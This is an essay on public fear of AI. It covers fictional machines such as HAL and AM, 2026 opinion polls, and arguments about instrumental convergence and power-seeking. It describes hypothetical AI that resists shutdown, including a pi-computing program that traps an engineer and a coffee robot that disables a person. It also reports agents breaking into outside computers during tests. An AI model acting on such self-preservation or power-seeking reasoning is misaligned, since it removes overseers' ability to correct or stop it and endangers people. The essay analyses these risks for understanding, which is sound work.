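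A machine with an irreversible trigger is like Skynet in that nobody can stop it. Someone who wanted to stop the robot Maria could at least try to persuade its inventor, Rotwang, but Skynet has no superior to appeal to. A machine can escape human control either by choosing its own goals or by having a trigger that can't be reversed. If control is what matters to audiences, autonomy frightens them mainly when it takes control away.

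Autonomy can even make a fictional machine safer than obedience would. In *The Angel of H.E.A.T.* (1983), an inventor plans to conquer the world with an army of robots. One of them, Andrea, falls in love with a woman on the other side and sacrifices herself to destroy the army. Jones identifies Andrea as the first female-looking robot weapon in live-action film to reject its creator's commands.

### Why HAL kills

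In *2001*, the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. After it wrongly reports a fault in the ship's antenna, the astronauts Dave Bowman and Frank Poole shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting it. HAL can't hear them, but it reads their lips. It kills Poole while he is outside the ship, turns off the life support of three hibernating crew members, and refuses to let Bowman back in.

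Kubrick's film leaves HAL's motives unclear. Arthur C. Clarke, who developed the story with him, explains them in the novel. HAL's makers had designed it to report information accurately, but it was ordered to hide the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole. In a passage quoted in LitCharts' *2001*, Clarke writes that even concealing the truth gave HAL a sense of wrongness that in a human "would have been called guilt". HAL began to make mistakes, the astronauts threatened to disconnect it, and it decided to defend itself and complete the mission alone. Clarke describes it as acting without rancour but without pity. In his sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two*, he adds that with the crew dead, HAL would no longer have had to lie to them.

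For all of these reasons, HAL kills as a means to an end. If it had no secret to keep and faced no threat of disconnection, it would have no reason to hurt anyone. Clarke's sequel supports this reading, because when HAL's creator restarts it, HAL willingly lets itself be destroyed so that a new crew can escape.

Kubrick gave Gelmis a different explanation of the murders, that HAL had an "acute emotional crisis" because it could not accept evidence that it was fallible. On this account, HAL is more like a person having a breakdown than one carrying out a plan. Many viewers had heard neither creator's explanation, so a machine can evidently be frightening even if the audience doesn't know why it kills.

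In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, a reprinted essay, Dennett (2020) considers how a lawyer might defend HAL. Its breakdown might count as insanity, or its training as a kind of brainwashing. Dennett thinks self-defence could work too. Bowman only removes HAL's memory units, which somebody could put back, so disconnecting HAL would have been assault rather than murder. But HAL may not have known that it could recover. Self-defence is a weaker excuse for killing the three sleeping astronauts, who weren't threatening to disconnect HAL. Dennett's other argument might excuse those killings. If HAL believed the mission mattered more than anything else, it faced the same dilemma as a human with that belief.

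Much of the fear in these scenes comes from the crew's dependence on HAL for air, doors and information. HAL also stays polite throughout, so its voice gives no warning. Yet viewers can feel sorry for HAL, which would be much harder if it had enjoyed the murders. The online essay *2001* points out that Bowman disconnects HAL almost wordlessly, mirroring HAL's silent killing of the sleeping crew, and that HAL pleads for its life as its mind fails.

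### Why AM tortures

In Harlan Ellison's short story, a military supercomputer called AM becomes conscious, wipes out almost all of humanity and keeps five people alive to torture. By the time of the story, AM has tortured them for 109 years. It starves them, alters their bodies and minds, and prevents them from killing themselves. In a speech that Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction* quotes, AM says that its complex contains 387.44 million miles of printed circuits, and that if the word "hate" were engraved on every tiny part of them, it would not express a billionth of AM's hatred.

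In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", the narrator, Ted, thinks the computer AM hates people because they gave it enormous intelligence but no freedom to move or create. Torturing the last survivors can't change that, so AM gains nothing from it beyond their suffering. This is malice in the strict sense, even if it is also revenge.

HAL wants the crew out of the way, and killing them achieves that, but AM in Ellison's story wants its victims alive. Ted, one of the five survivors, realises that although they can't kill themselves, AM can't stop them from killing one another. He and Ellen kill the other three, and then he kills her. AM responds by altering Ted's sense of time and turning him into a soft, slow creature that cannot harm itself, so a reader may fear survival more than death.

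AM needs victims, so Ted can deprive it of something it needs. HAL's crew have no similar power over HAL, because it believes it can complete the mission without them.

Malice accounts for surprisingly little of AM's death toll. Skynet also nearly exterminates humanity, but does so because it considers people a threat. In both stories, the number of deaths depends on the machine's access to weapons. AM's hatred explains how it treats the survivors, who take up most of Ellison's story.

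Susana Martinez-Conde, the neuroscientist who wrote the Scientific American article, finds AM's motive the hardest part of the story to accept. She suggests that a conscious machine without programmed emotions might not want to do anything at all. This objection is less of a problem for HAL because, as Dennett points out, the law does not require a murderer to have feelings, and many computer programs already have simple versions of purposes and beliefs. A reader who thinks machines can't hate might therefore dismiss AM but still worry about HAL.

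### What larger surveys of stories found

A handful of famous examples could give a misleading picture of what people have written. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted the main hopes and fears about AI into four pairs:

- People hope for much longer lives, but fear losing their identity.
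- They hope for a life free of work, but fear becoming redundant.
- They hope AI will fulfil their desires, but fear that humans will stop needing one another.
- They hope AI will give them power over others, but fear that it will turn against them.

Cave and Dihal think each hope turns into its paired fear when people lose control of the machines. Skynet illustrates the last pair, because the military built it to gain power over enemies and then lost control of it.

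Only the fear of an uprising requires machines to turn on people. A perfectly obedient machine could still take people's jobs or replace their friends. Losing work is what psychologists call a realistic threat, and losing one's identity resembles the identity threat they measure, so these categories of fear also fit the experiments on robots reasonably well.

The four categories show the range of fears in the works, but not how common each one is. Uprising covers both Skynet and AM, so it doesn't distinguish rebellion from malice. *Scary Robots* turned the eight hopes and fears into survey claims to find out whether the public shares these fears.

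Jones looked at about 350 live-action films with robots or AI and found 135 with at least one female-presenting machine. In 80 of those films, such machines served as girlfriends, sex robots or seductresses. Just under a third of the 135 (43 films, from 1927 to 2023) featured female-presenting autonomous weapons, which Jones defines as robotic weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

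Early female robots in fiction usually served a man. In two comedies of the 1960s, the villain Dr Goldfoot sends robots in gold bikinis to marry rich men for their money, or to seduce and kill his targets. Later robots more often acted for themselves, although film-makers kept returning to the older type. Jones describes an overall change from controlled seductresses to uncontrolled agents.

Jones also connects this change to real military technology, female-voiced assistants and changing expectations of women, so it may not mean that audiences have become more afraid of autonomy. A film-maker who dropped the seductive robot because she seemed old-fashioned might have made the machine more independent without thinking about autonomy.

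### Whether rebellion is a Western story

Some people think that fear of rebellious machines is a Western habit and that Japanese stories treat robots as friends. They often cite Astro Boy, the heroic robot child whom Osamu Tezuka created in the early 1950s.

Western writers have returned to rebellion many times since *R.U.R.*, but the earliest machines in their tradition don't rebel. The Royal Society and the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* trace stories about intelligent machines back to Homer. In the *Iliad*, the god Hephaestus forges golden women who help him move around his workshop. In the *Argonautica*, a later Greek epic, a bronze giant called Talos is dangerous to visitors because his job is to guard Crete.

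Fiction from outside the West also features rebellious machines. In Tezuka's manga *Metropolis* (1949), an artificial child leads robots in a revolt against humans. In the Indian film *Enthiran* (2010), a robot with human feelings falls in love with its maker's girlfriend. After a rival scientist has it rebuilt, it leads an army of copies of itself.

Jones's results seem at first to support the Western claim. Her wider survey included Japanese and Indian films, but the female-presenting weapons appeared only in films from the United States, Britain, Australia, Germany, Hong Kong and South Korea, and mostly from the first two. But she excluded animation, where many famous Japanese robots appear, and in this part of her study she also left out male-presenting machines such as the robot in *Enthiran*.

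Even Japanese material about real weapons portrays robots in mixed ways. Bernhard Seidl's chapter on Japan, in the same book as Jones's, includes a picture of Astro Boy but also a manga introduction about whether killer robots are coming.

These examples disprove the claim that only Western writers imagine machines rebelling. Friendly robots could still be more common in Japanese fiction. Finding out would require counting stories from each country, including animated and untranslated ones.

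### Writers need antagonists

Stories show that people can find a certain kind of machine frightening, but the number of such stories is much weaker evidence of how many people fear it. Writers need antagonists, and a machine that deliberately opposes the hero can argue with him and set traps. Kubrick told Gelmis that HAL was the central character in its part of the film because it "took all the initiatives" and caused all the problems.

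Suppose writers think of 100 stories about dangerous machines, 10 with malicious machines and 90 with careless ones. If studios film five of each kind, half the machines on screen are malicious, compared with a tenth of those the writers imagined. Horror films may narrow the choice further, if Carroll is right that their monsters must seem impure as well as threatening.

Writers who need an antagonist probably have more reason to make a machine autonomous than to make it malicious. HAL, Skynet and the shark in Jaws all work well as antagonists without hating anyone, because their goals conflict with the heroes' survival. It's harder to build a plot around a machine with no goals, and Kubrick surrounded the Doomsday Machine with generals and politicians who had many goals. Fiction may therefore exaggerate people's fear of autonomous machines as well as their fear of cruel ones.

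Audiences also choose these stories for fun, and may most enjoy being frightened by machines they never expect to meet. Someone who loves films about killer robots might worry more about losing her job to a machine than about being attacked by one.

Writers can also use malice to explain an attack when they have run out of other reasons. Hunger was enough to explain the shark's attacks in the original *Jaws*, but the plot of *Jaws: The Revenge*, the fourth film, depends on a shark with a grudge.

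## Surveys of what people fear from robots, weapons and AI

When reporters ask people what worries them about AI, some talk about work first. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned *The Terminator* in an interview in October 2026, but his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take jobs like his. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes him and reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

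About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. The answer about control is hard to interpret, because people might want someone to supervise AI in case it makes mistakes or in case it disobeys.

### Misuse and machines that act alone

Quinnipiac University pollsters asked Americans whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. In the results, released on 30 September as *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose AI agents.

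Respondents who feared both had to pick one, so more than a third of Americans may worry about autonomous AI. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports the two worries separately, based on CBS News and YouGov interviews with 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others.

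People can worry about an AI without imagining that it chooses its own goals. Some autonomy may still be part of what they fear, because a criminal could give an AI agent a goal and let it work out the means. But a criminal could also use an AI that only writes convincing emails.

The more common worry may well involve malice too, but it would be the malice of the person using the machine. Even that person may not be malicious, since a swindler who uses AI to empty bank accounts harms people as a means of getting money.

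People may also worry more about misuse because they think it is more likely, not because they think it would be worse. Suppose a woman sees a 50 per cent chance of a serious misuse of AI, which she rates 2 for badness, and a 5 per cent chance of an AI escaping control, which she rates 15. Multiplying probability by badness gives 1.0 for misuse and 0.75 for escape. She could reasonably tell Quinnipiac that misuse concerned her more, although she thinks an escape would be over seven times as bad.

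### Jobs, hacking and extinction

Many of the other harms that people expect from AI don't require it to turn on anyone. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, adults said how much risk they saw in several possible results of AI's growth. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) gives the share who saw a "high risk" of each:

- AI hacking secure computer systems: 73 per cent
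- The elimination of many jobs: 65 per cent
- People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI: 62 per cent
- Greater economic inequality: 54 per cent
- Human extinction: 33 per cent

The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that pollsters interviewed 2,545 people on 9–13 October but put some questions to only half of them. Among the fears in the poll, an obedient machine could cause the loss of jobs and judgement, and either an AI agent or a person using one could do the hacking. Extinction, the fear closest to the films, ranked last.

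Worry about work is even more common when pollsters ask only whether AI threatens workers. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll, completed on 5 October, in which 84 per cent of registered voters said it does. Fewer said the same of competition from foreign workers (74 per cent) or large corporations (73 per cent).

Political scientists at the University of Zurich also found that people were much more concerned about AI's immediate harms, such as biased decisions and job losses, than about threats to humanity's existence. Their three preregistered online experiments, described in Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate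 harms or its benefits.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. People can evidently fear both, which is another reason to be careful with polls that make them choose.

### Saying and doing

Researchers at Chapman University in California have surveyed Americans' fears since 2014, and in 2026 they asked about AI for the first time. Of more than 1,200 people, 51.9 per cent feared AI harming the political process and 49.7 per cent feared it harming the economy, according to Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear*. By comparison, 51.8 per cent feared a loved one becoming gravely ill. The differences between these figures are smaller than the margin of error of 3.79 points, so their order means little. People can also tell a pollster they fear something they rarely think about.

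The most common fear was of corrupt government officials, reported by 61.1 per cent of respondents. Most were probably expressing a settled belief that corruption is bad and widespread, rather than the kind of fear they would feel if a stranger followed them home. Those who said they feared AI's effect on politics may have meant something similar.

Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that Americans were also more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of not having enough money for the future. Yet many of them probably spend more time worrying about their bills than about AI. The 84 per cent of voters who called AI a threat to workers may not all fear it for themselves either. A retired teacher, for example, can believe that AI threatens American workers without fearing it personally.

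People also want milder action on AI than their stated fears might suggest. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. In the ABC poll, 57 per cent thought AI was bad for society, while 50 per cent thought it was good for them personally.

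The fear may still be serious. Many people told CBS that the United States had to develop AI faster than China, so they may have been weighing one fear against another. Others may think objecting is pointless. Theusch said he could do nothing to control it.

### The same fear in different words

Pollsters have asked in several ways about AI destroying humanity and got very different answers. The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, produced one of the earlier figures in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey.

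| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | Agree that AI is likely to cause human extinction | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, reported by CNA, October 2026 | AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind (voters only) | 62% |
| ABC News, October 2026 | High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |

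The three polls from 2026 came within a few weeks of each other, so a change in public opinion is unlikely to explain the 40-point gap. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 per cent could truthfully say that it could happen and that she was somewhat concerned, but she probably wouldn't call it a high risk. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38 per cent were "very concerned", which is much closer to the ABC figure.

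AIMS also includes statements about perceived harm. One of them, which Pauketat and colleagues used in their experiments on Corion, is that robots and AIs "may be harmful" to future generations. A cautious person could agree with that about almost any technology.

In a Russian poll on 3–6 November 2026, Russian Field and Naked Science asked 1,800 adults whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. Fifty-nine per cent called them definitely or probably justified and 31 per cent called them exaggerated, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026). The share calling them justified rose with age, from 49 per cent of those under 30 to 68 per cent of those over 60. In the American polls by AP-NORC and ABC, younger people were more worried than older people, though the questions were different.

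None of these pollsters asked whether people thought an AI would want to hurt them. The CBS question about models acting "on their own to harm people" comes closest, but it doesn't specify a motive. Someone could say yes while imagining AM, the computer that tortures people out of hatred, or an AI that shuts down a hospital's power supply to get more electricity for itself.

A pollster could ask people who worry that autonomous AI will hurt people to choose the most likely reason: the AI makes a mistake, it doesn't care who gets hurt, it needs to hurt people to reach some other goal, or it wants them to suffer. If few chose the last answer, widespread worry about autonomous AI would be good evidence that people can fear a machine without thinking it malicious.

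### Before and after the agents broke out

From July 2026, AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Nobody had ordered this harm, so if autonomy is what people fear, the news should have made them more afraid.

The polls that can be compared with earlier ones show little change. Sixty-two per cent of voters thought AI could get out of control, roughly the same share as in August 2025. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in its March poll. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 per cent in August (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). If the August poll was about the same size, that 3-point rise could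 easily be chance.

In the same poll, 69 per cent said they had followed reports that AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight, so people hadn't simply missed the news about AI. Perhaps the incidents confirmed what those who expected AI to get out of control already believed. If someone had already answered yes to a yes-or-no question, her answer wouldn't show that she had become more frightened. None of these comparisons used a question specifically about AI agents acting alone, where a change would be most likely to appear.

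### AI as a judge, a doctor or a priest

People may also fear an AI because they think it lacks a trait that its job requires. Dong, Conway and colleagues tested this idea in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* by surveying 500 people in each of 20 countries. Participants rated how far a good doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist should have each of eight traits: warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative. They then rated how far AI could have these traits at its full potential. Finally, they rated how afraid they were of AI in each job, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (extremely).

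The researchers counted how many of a job's eight requirements each person thought AI could meet. For example, if someone wanted a judge to score 90 for fairness and thought AI could reach only 70, AI failed that requirement. As predicted, people who thought AI could meet more of the requirements were less afraid, but the difference was tiny. Fear was about one point lower for each additional requirement they thought AI could meet, and the number of requirements met explained only 0.4 per cent of the variation in fear.

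The pattern was much stronger in the averages for each job in each country, where matches explained about 40 per cent of the variation. Averaging over 500 people cancels out many personal differences, such as a habit of picking high numbers, so a weak tendency becomes easier to see. Part of the 40 per cent also comes from differences between the jobs, and the figure fell to about 15 per cent when Dong and colleagues allowed for these. Their model is therefore better at predicting which jobs a country will fear giving to AI than at explaining why some people are more afraid than others.

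Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States (above 64) and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China (below 53). AI judges were the most or second most feared role in all 20 countries, and people feared them more than the model predicted. A judge can send someone to prison, so people may have been thinking about the judge's power over them as well as its character.

The survey's eight traits did not include malice. An AI nurse that scores zero for warmth may be cold without being malicious, and a patient has reason to fear an incompetent AI doctor even if it seems kind. The survey also didn't vary whether a human would supervise the AI.

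The Pew Research Center did ask about supervision when it polled more than 3,400 Americans on healthcare in June 2026, before the disclosures about AI agents. According to CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims*, 41 per cent didn't want AI making a diagnosis on its own, while more than half were open to it analysing scans and test results under a professional's supervision. This looks like an objection to autonomy, though a diagnosis is also a bigger decision than reading a scan. Sixty per cent were uncomfortable with doctors using AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, even though the doctor would presumably still be in charge.

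### Autonomous weapons

Survey questions about autonomous weapons raise the issue of autonomy more directly. In 2018 Ipsos asked people in 26 countries about the use of such weapons in war, and 61 per cent opposed it. Of those opposed, 66 per cent said machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54 per cent said the weapons would be unaccountable. Neither objection depends on the weapons being malicious, and a person could hold these moral and legal objections without being afraid.

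The American political scientist Michael Horowitz suspected that people's opposition to autonomous weapons depended on how much pollsters told them. In two survey experiments, reported in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Americans were more supportive of developing the weapons when told that other countries or armed groups might do so, and more willing to use them when told this would protect American troops.

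Support for a weapon is a poor measure of how threatening people find it. Many people who want their country to keep nuclear weapons are terrified of nuclear war. Similarly, someone who learns that an enemy may build autonomous weapons has a new reason to fear them, and may want her own country to have them for that reason. So people who support autonomous weapons once they understand the circumstances may still be troubled by the weapons' autonomy.

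Films may affect these opinions too. In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had seen more of the frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The link was stronger among the heaviest viewers when the researchers reminded them of popular culture before asking their opinion. But people who already distrusted armed machines may have been more drawn to these films.

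The wording of a poll question can remind people of films about killer robots, even if the question doesn't mention any. "Killer robot" makes killing sound like the robot's own purpose, while "autonomous weapon" allows for a commander who sent it. If a poll used one term for half the respondents and the other term for the rest, but gave everyone the same description of what the machine does, any difference in their fear would come from the term.

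## Arguments that AI could be dangerous without malice

Polls show that many Americans worry about AI acting on its own, but not whether it would hurt anyone if it did. The case that AI much more capable than people could be dangerous rests largely on argument, because nobody has built such AI yet.

The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a short version of the best-known argument in 2015, while answering questions from Reddit users. He thought the real risk was competence rather than malice, and compared humanity to ants. A person in charge of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, but if there is an anthill in the valley she floods, the ants will drown.

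The full argument has two premises. One is that a machine's intelligence doesn't determine its goals. The other is that machines with very different goals would find many of the same things useful, including things people need.

### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the first premise the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant machine could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or of calculating the digits of pi forever.

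Bostrom argues that an intelligent machine might not see that counting sand is pointless, because by "intelligence" he means only skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. He may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine might plan very well without fully understanding them.

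The thesis has some exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also covers only which agents are possible, not which ones people will build. Bostrom adds, though, that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with humanlike values.

The thesis allows for a malicious superintelligence but does not make one likely. Bostrom thinks people expect humanlike motives in machines out of habit, and he quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on old science-fiction magazines. Their covers showed insect-like aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists had given the aliens human tastes, even though a creature that evolved separately would have no reason to find women attractive. Someone who assumes that an AI will hate people, or that it will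 be kind, may be making the same mistake.

### Useful steps towards almost any goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro contributed most to the second premise. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm unless people design them carefully. His example was a robot that plays chess. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) condensed the point about survival, reasoning that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play while it is off. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that money would help the robot, because it could buy chess books and hire tutors. It might also spread copies of itself, so that the loss of one would matter less.

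Bostrom calls his version the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that some intermediate aims would improve an agent's chances of reaching a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: surviving, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. For instance, an agent whose goal is to calculate pi has a reason to keep that goal, because it would calculate fewer digits if somebody gave it a different one.

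Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the machine feels and might resist. Most people fill in their tax returns, but nobody would call that a drive. They do it because not doing it would get in the way of other things they want. Similarly, a machine could keep people from using its off switch because being turned off would get in the way of its goals.

Preserving its goals, gathering resources and becoming smarter are useful to an agent only in some situations. An agent might agree to change its goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain. It might not gather more resources if doing so took too much effort or if rivals had already taken them. An agent with reliable expert advisers may gain little from becoming smarter. Bostrom therefore describes a tendency whose strength depends on the machine and its surroundings.

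### A program that calculates pi

Suppose a company gives a very capable program internet access and the goal of calculating as many digits of pi as it can. The program gives no weight to anything else. The table shows what it does, starting with harmless actions.

| What the program does | Why this produces more digits | Harm to people | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on the company's computer | It does the calculation | None | None |
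| Earns money online and rents more computers | They share the work | None | None |
| Takes over a hospital's computers | They cost nothing to use | Patients miss treatment | Side effect |
| Locks the doors on an engineer coming to switch it off | It keeps running | The engineer is trapped | Means |
| Covers farmland with data centres and solar panels | They add computing power | People go hungry | Side effect |

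The program first causes harm in the third row, when it starts to use something that other people need. It would have used idle computers instead if they had been as easy to take. In the fourth row, by contrast, the program traps the engineer on purpose, but it would have no reason to lock the doors if he were coming to deliver the post or if the switch didn't work. None of the steps in the table involves hatred, and adding it would not help to explain them.

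The fourth step follows from arithmetic. Suppose the program calculates a billion digits a day and is due to run for 1,000 days, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the engineer will switch it off before it starts. On average it will produce 900 billion digits. If it spends ten days making sure that nobody can switch it off, it will produce 990 billion. Its goal counts only digits, so what happens to the engineer doesn't affect the comparison.

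If the designers had made the program count each injury as a loss of 200 billion digits, it would have left the engineer alone, but it would still have had a reason to compute those 90 billion digits. It might have computed most of them by copying itself to a computer he didn't know about. A penalty for one kind of harm doesn't remove the reason to avoid shutdown. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a sceptical blog post, sums up Omohundro's claim as the idea that a machine's goals will always justify the means. That is true of the pi program only because its designers included nothing but digits in its goal.

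A goal with an end point is safer, though perhaps not entirely safe. Bostrom imagines an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check and recheck that there really are 32. Each check would gain it less than the last, but it would keep checking if it had nothing better to do and the checks were free. Even a small electricity cost would eventually make it stop.

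In the worst case, the program would treat everyone as it treated the engineer. Bostrom notes that people might be a threat to such an agent and are certainly a physical resource. Yudkowsky similarly wrote in 2008 that an AI could have a use for your atoms without loving or hating you. To be this dangerous, the program would have to understand what a switch is, plan years ahead and be able to overpower everyone who tried to stop it, none of which a pocket calculator can do.

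### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Omohundro and Bostrom argued from examples, while Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a mathematical result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* about when seeking power is the best way to reach a goal. They work with Markov decision processes, simplified worlds made up of states, the actions available in each, and the chance that an action will lead from one state to another. A reward function represents a goal by giving every state a score. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward possible.

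A small example shows how the proof works. A robot stands at a fork. The left path leads to a room where it shuts down for good, and the right path leads to three other rooms, any of which it can stay in. Each of the four rooms has a different reward, from 1 to 4. The robot's only goal is to maximize its average reward in the long run, so it should go to the room worth 4.

There are 24 ways to distribute the four rewards among the four rooms. The shutdown room, on the left, gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so going right is best in the other 18. With 999 rooms on the right, shutdown would be best in only one case in 1,000. The robot doesn't need to fear death to avoid the shutdown room, because the highest reward is usually in another room.

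Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it roughly by how well an agent could do on average if its goal were picked at random. If each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot stuck in the shutdown room can expect a reward of 1/2. A robot that can choose among three rooms can expect 3/4, because the best of three random numbers is usually higher than a single one. Going right, toward the three rooms, therefore gives the robot more power and is usually the better choice.

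The theorem extends this reasoning to any world where one set of options contains a copy of another set plus additional options. It applies to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. For most ways of scoring the game, including ones nothing like the real score, the best long-run policy avoids immediate capture, because a living player can reach thousands of final states and a dead player only one.

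The proof has several limits, most of which they point out themselves:

- It covers optimal policies in finite worlds. Real AI systems usually see only part of their surroundings, and training rarely makes their behaviour optimal.
- It counts all the rearrangements of a reward function equally. Designers don't choose goals by shuffling rewards, and they usually try to choose good ones.
- The result about avoiding shutdown assumes that the agent cares about the distant future. If the robot at the fork cared only about its next step, left and right would be equally likely to be best.
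- Gaining power isn't always worthwhile. In one of their examples, the move that leads to more power (3/4 instead of 2/3) is the better choice only a third of the time.
- Nothing in the theorem is about harming people. A robot crossing a room would tend not to smash a vase, for the same reason that it would tend to avoid shutdown, because a broken vase leaves it with fewer options.

Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet understand when policies that seek power also take it away from others, which is the question that matters most for judging danger. They expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but say they haven't proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

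*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) later removed one of the limits by showing that the result doesn't require perfect choices. The result also holds for many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect them towards different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this to trained systems and predicts that, for most reward functions, they will tend to seek power insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on. The theorem cannot establish how far real systems optimise that reward.

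### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun think that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a desire for power. Pinker has said that stories of AI taking over project the psychology of an alpha male onto a machine. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that humans have a drive to survive and dominate because they evolved in competition with one another. In their view, nobody needs to build that drive into an AI, so a very intelligent AI could follow instructions without trying to dominate people.

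Pinker's argument is a good objection to AM, the computer that tortures people out of hatred in Harlan Ellison's story, but it doesn't apply to the pi program, which never had a drive to dominate. His separation of intelligence from goals is very close to the orthogonality thesis. Pinker concludes from it that AI needn't have power as a goal, while Bostrom thinks that AI may seek power as a means to some other goal.

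The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to LeCun in a 2019 online debate by describing a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. In this scenario, a person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that would disable the person. The robot's best policy is to press the button, even if it has no survival instinct and no interest in power.

LeCun answered that only a very foolish engineer would build a powerful machine with such a goal and no safeguards. He said a competent engineer would include terms in the goal that protect people, and keep the ability to add more if the machine misbehaved. This objection is harder to answer than the one about dominance, because LeCun accepts the reasoning behind the coffee robot example but denies that anyone would build such a robot.

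Whether LeCun is right depends on how hard it is to specify a goal. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) doubt that anyone can list in advance everything an AI mustn't do, just as lawmakers can't write a tax code without loopholes. They retell a story, probably invented, about a factory that made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails when its quota was for number, and a few enormous ones when its quota was for weight. A more capable factory would have met either quota even more thoroughly. An AI can also behave correctly throughout its training yet learn a different goal from the one its designers intended.

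People can add a safeguard after a machine misbehaves only if the machine doesn't stop them. Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to stop people from changing its goal. The engineers LeCun describes could still correct a machine that was too weak to resist or had learned to accept correction. Bostrom and LeCun therefore disagree partly about whether mistakes will show up while they are still easy to fix.

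Pinker also objects that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to know that its makers didn't want it to. In his view, weighing conflicting aims sensibly is part of intelligence. But an agent can know what people want without caring about it, just as a swindler usually knows that his victims want to keep their money.

The point that AI systems didn't evolve to dominate anybody has become weaker as AI has changed. Companies train language models on huge amounts of human writing, including a great deal by and about people who tried to dominate others. Bengio and colleagues expect a system that learns to imitate people to pick up their goals and their malice. A particular prompt could lead it to imitate a particular kind of person, possibly an unkind one. The scenarios that Bengio and colleagues worry about don't involve a machine that behaves like a villain in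 a film, but their account allows for one.

### How much the danger depends on autonomy

The pi program chooses its own means, but the company gave it its goal, and it resists shutdown only because shutdown would interfere with its job. Like the robot at the off switch, it can be dangerous without autonomy in the strongest sense. A machine that sometimes switched goals might even be safer, because it would have less reason to defend the first one.

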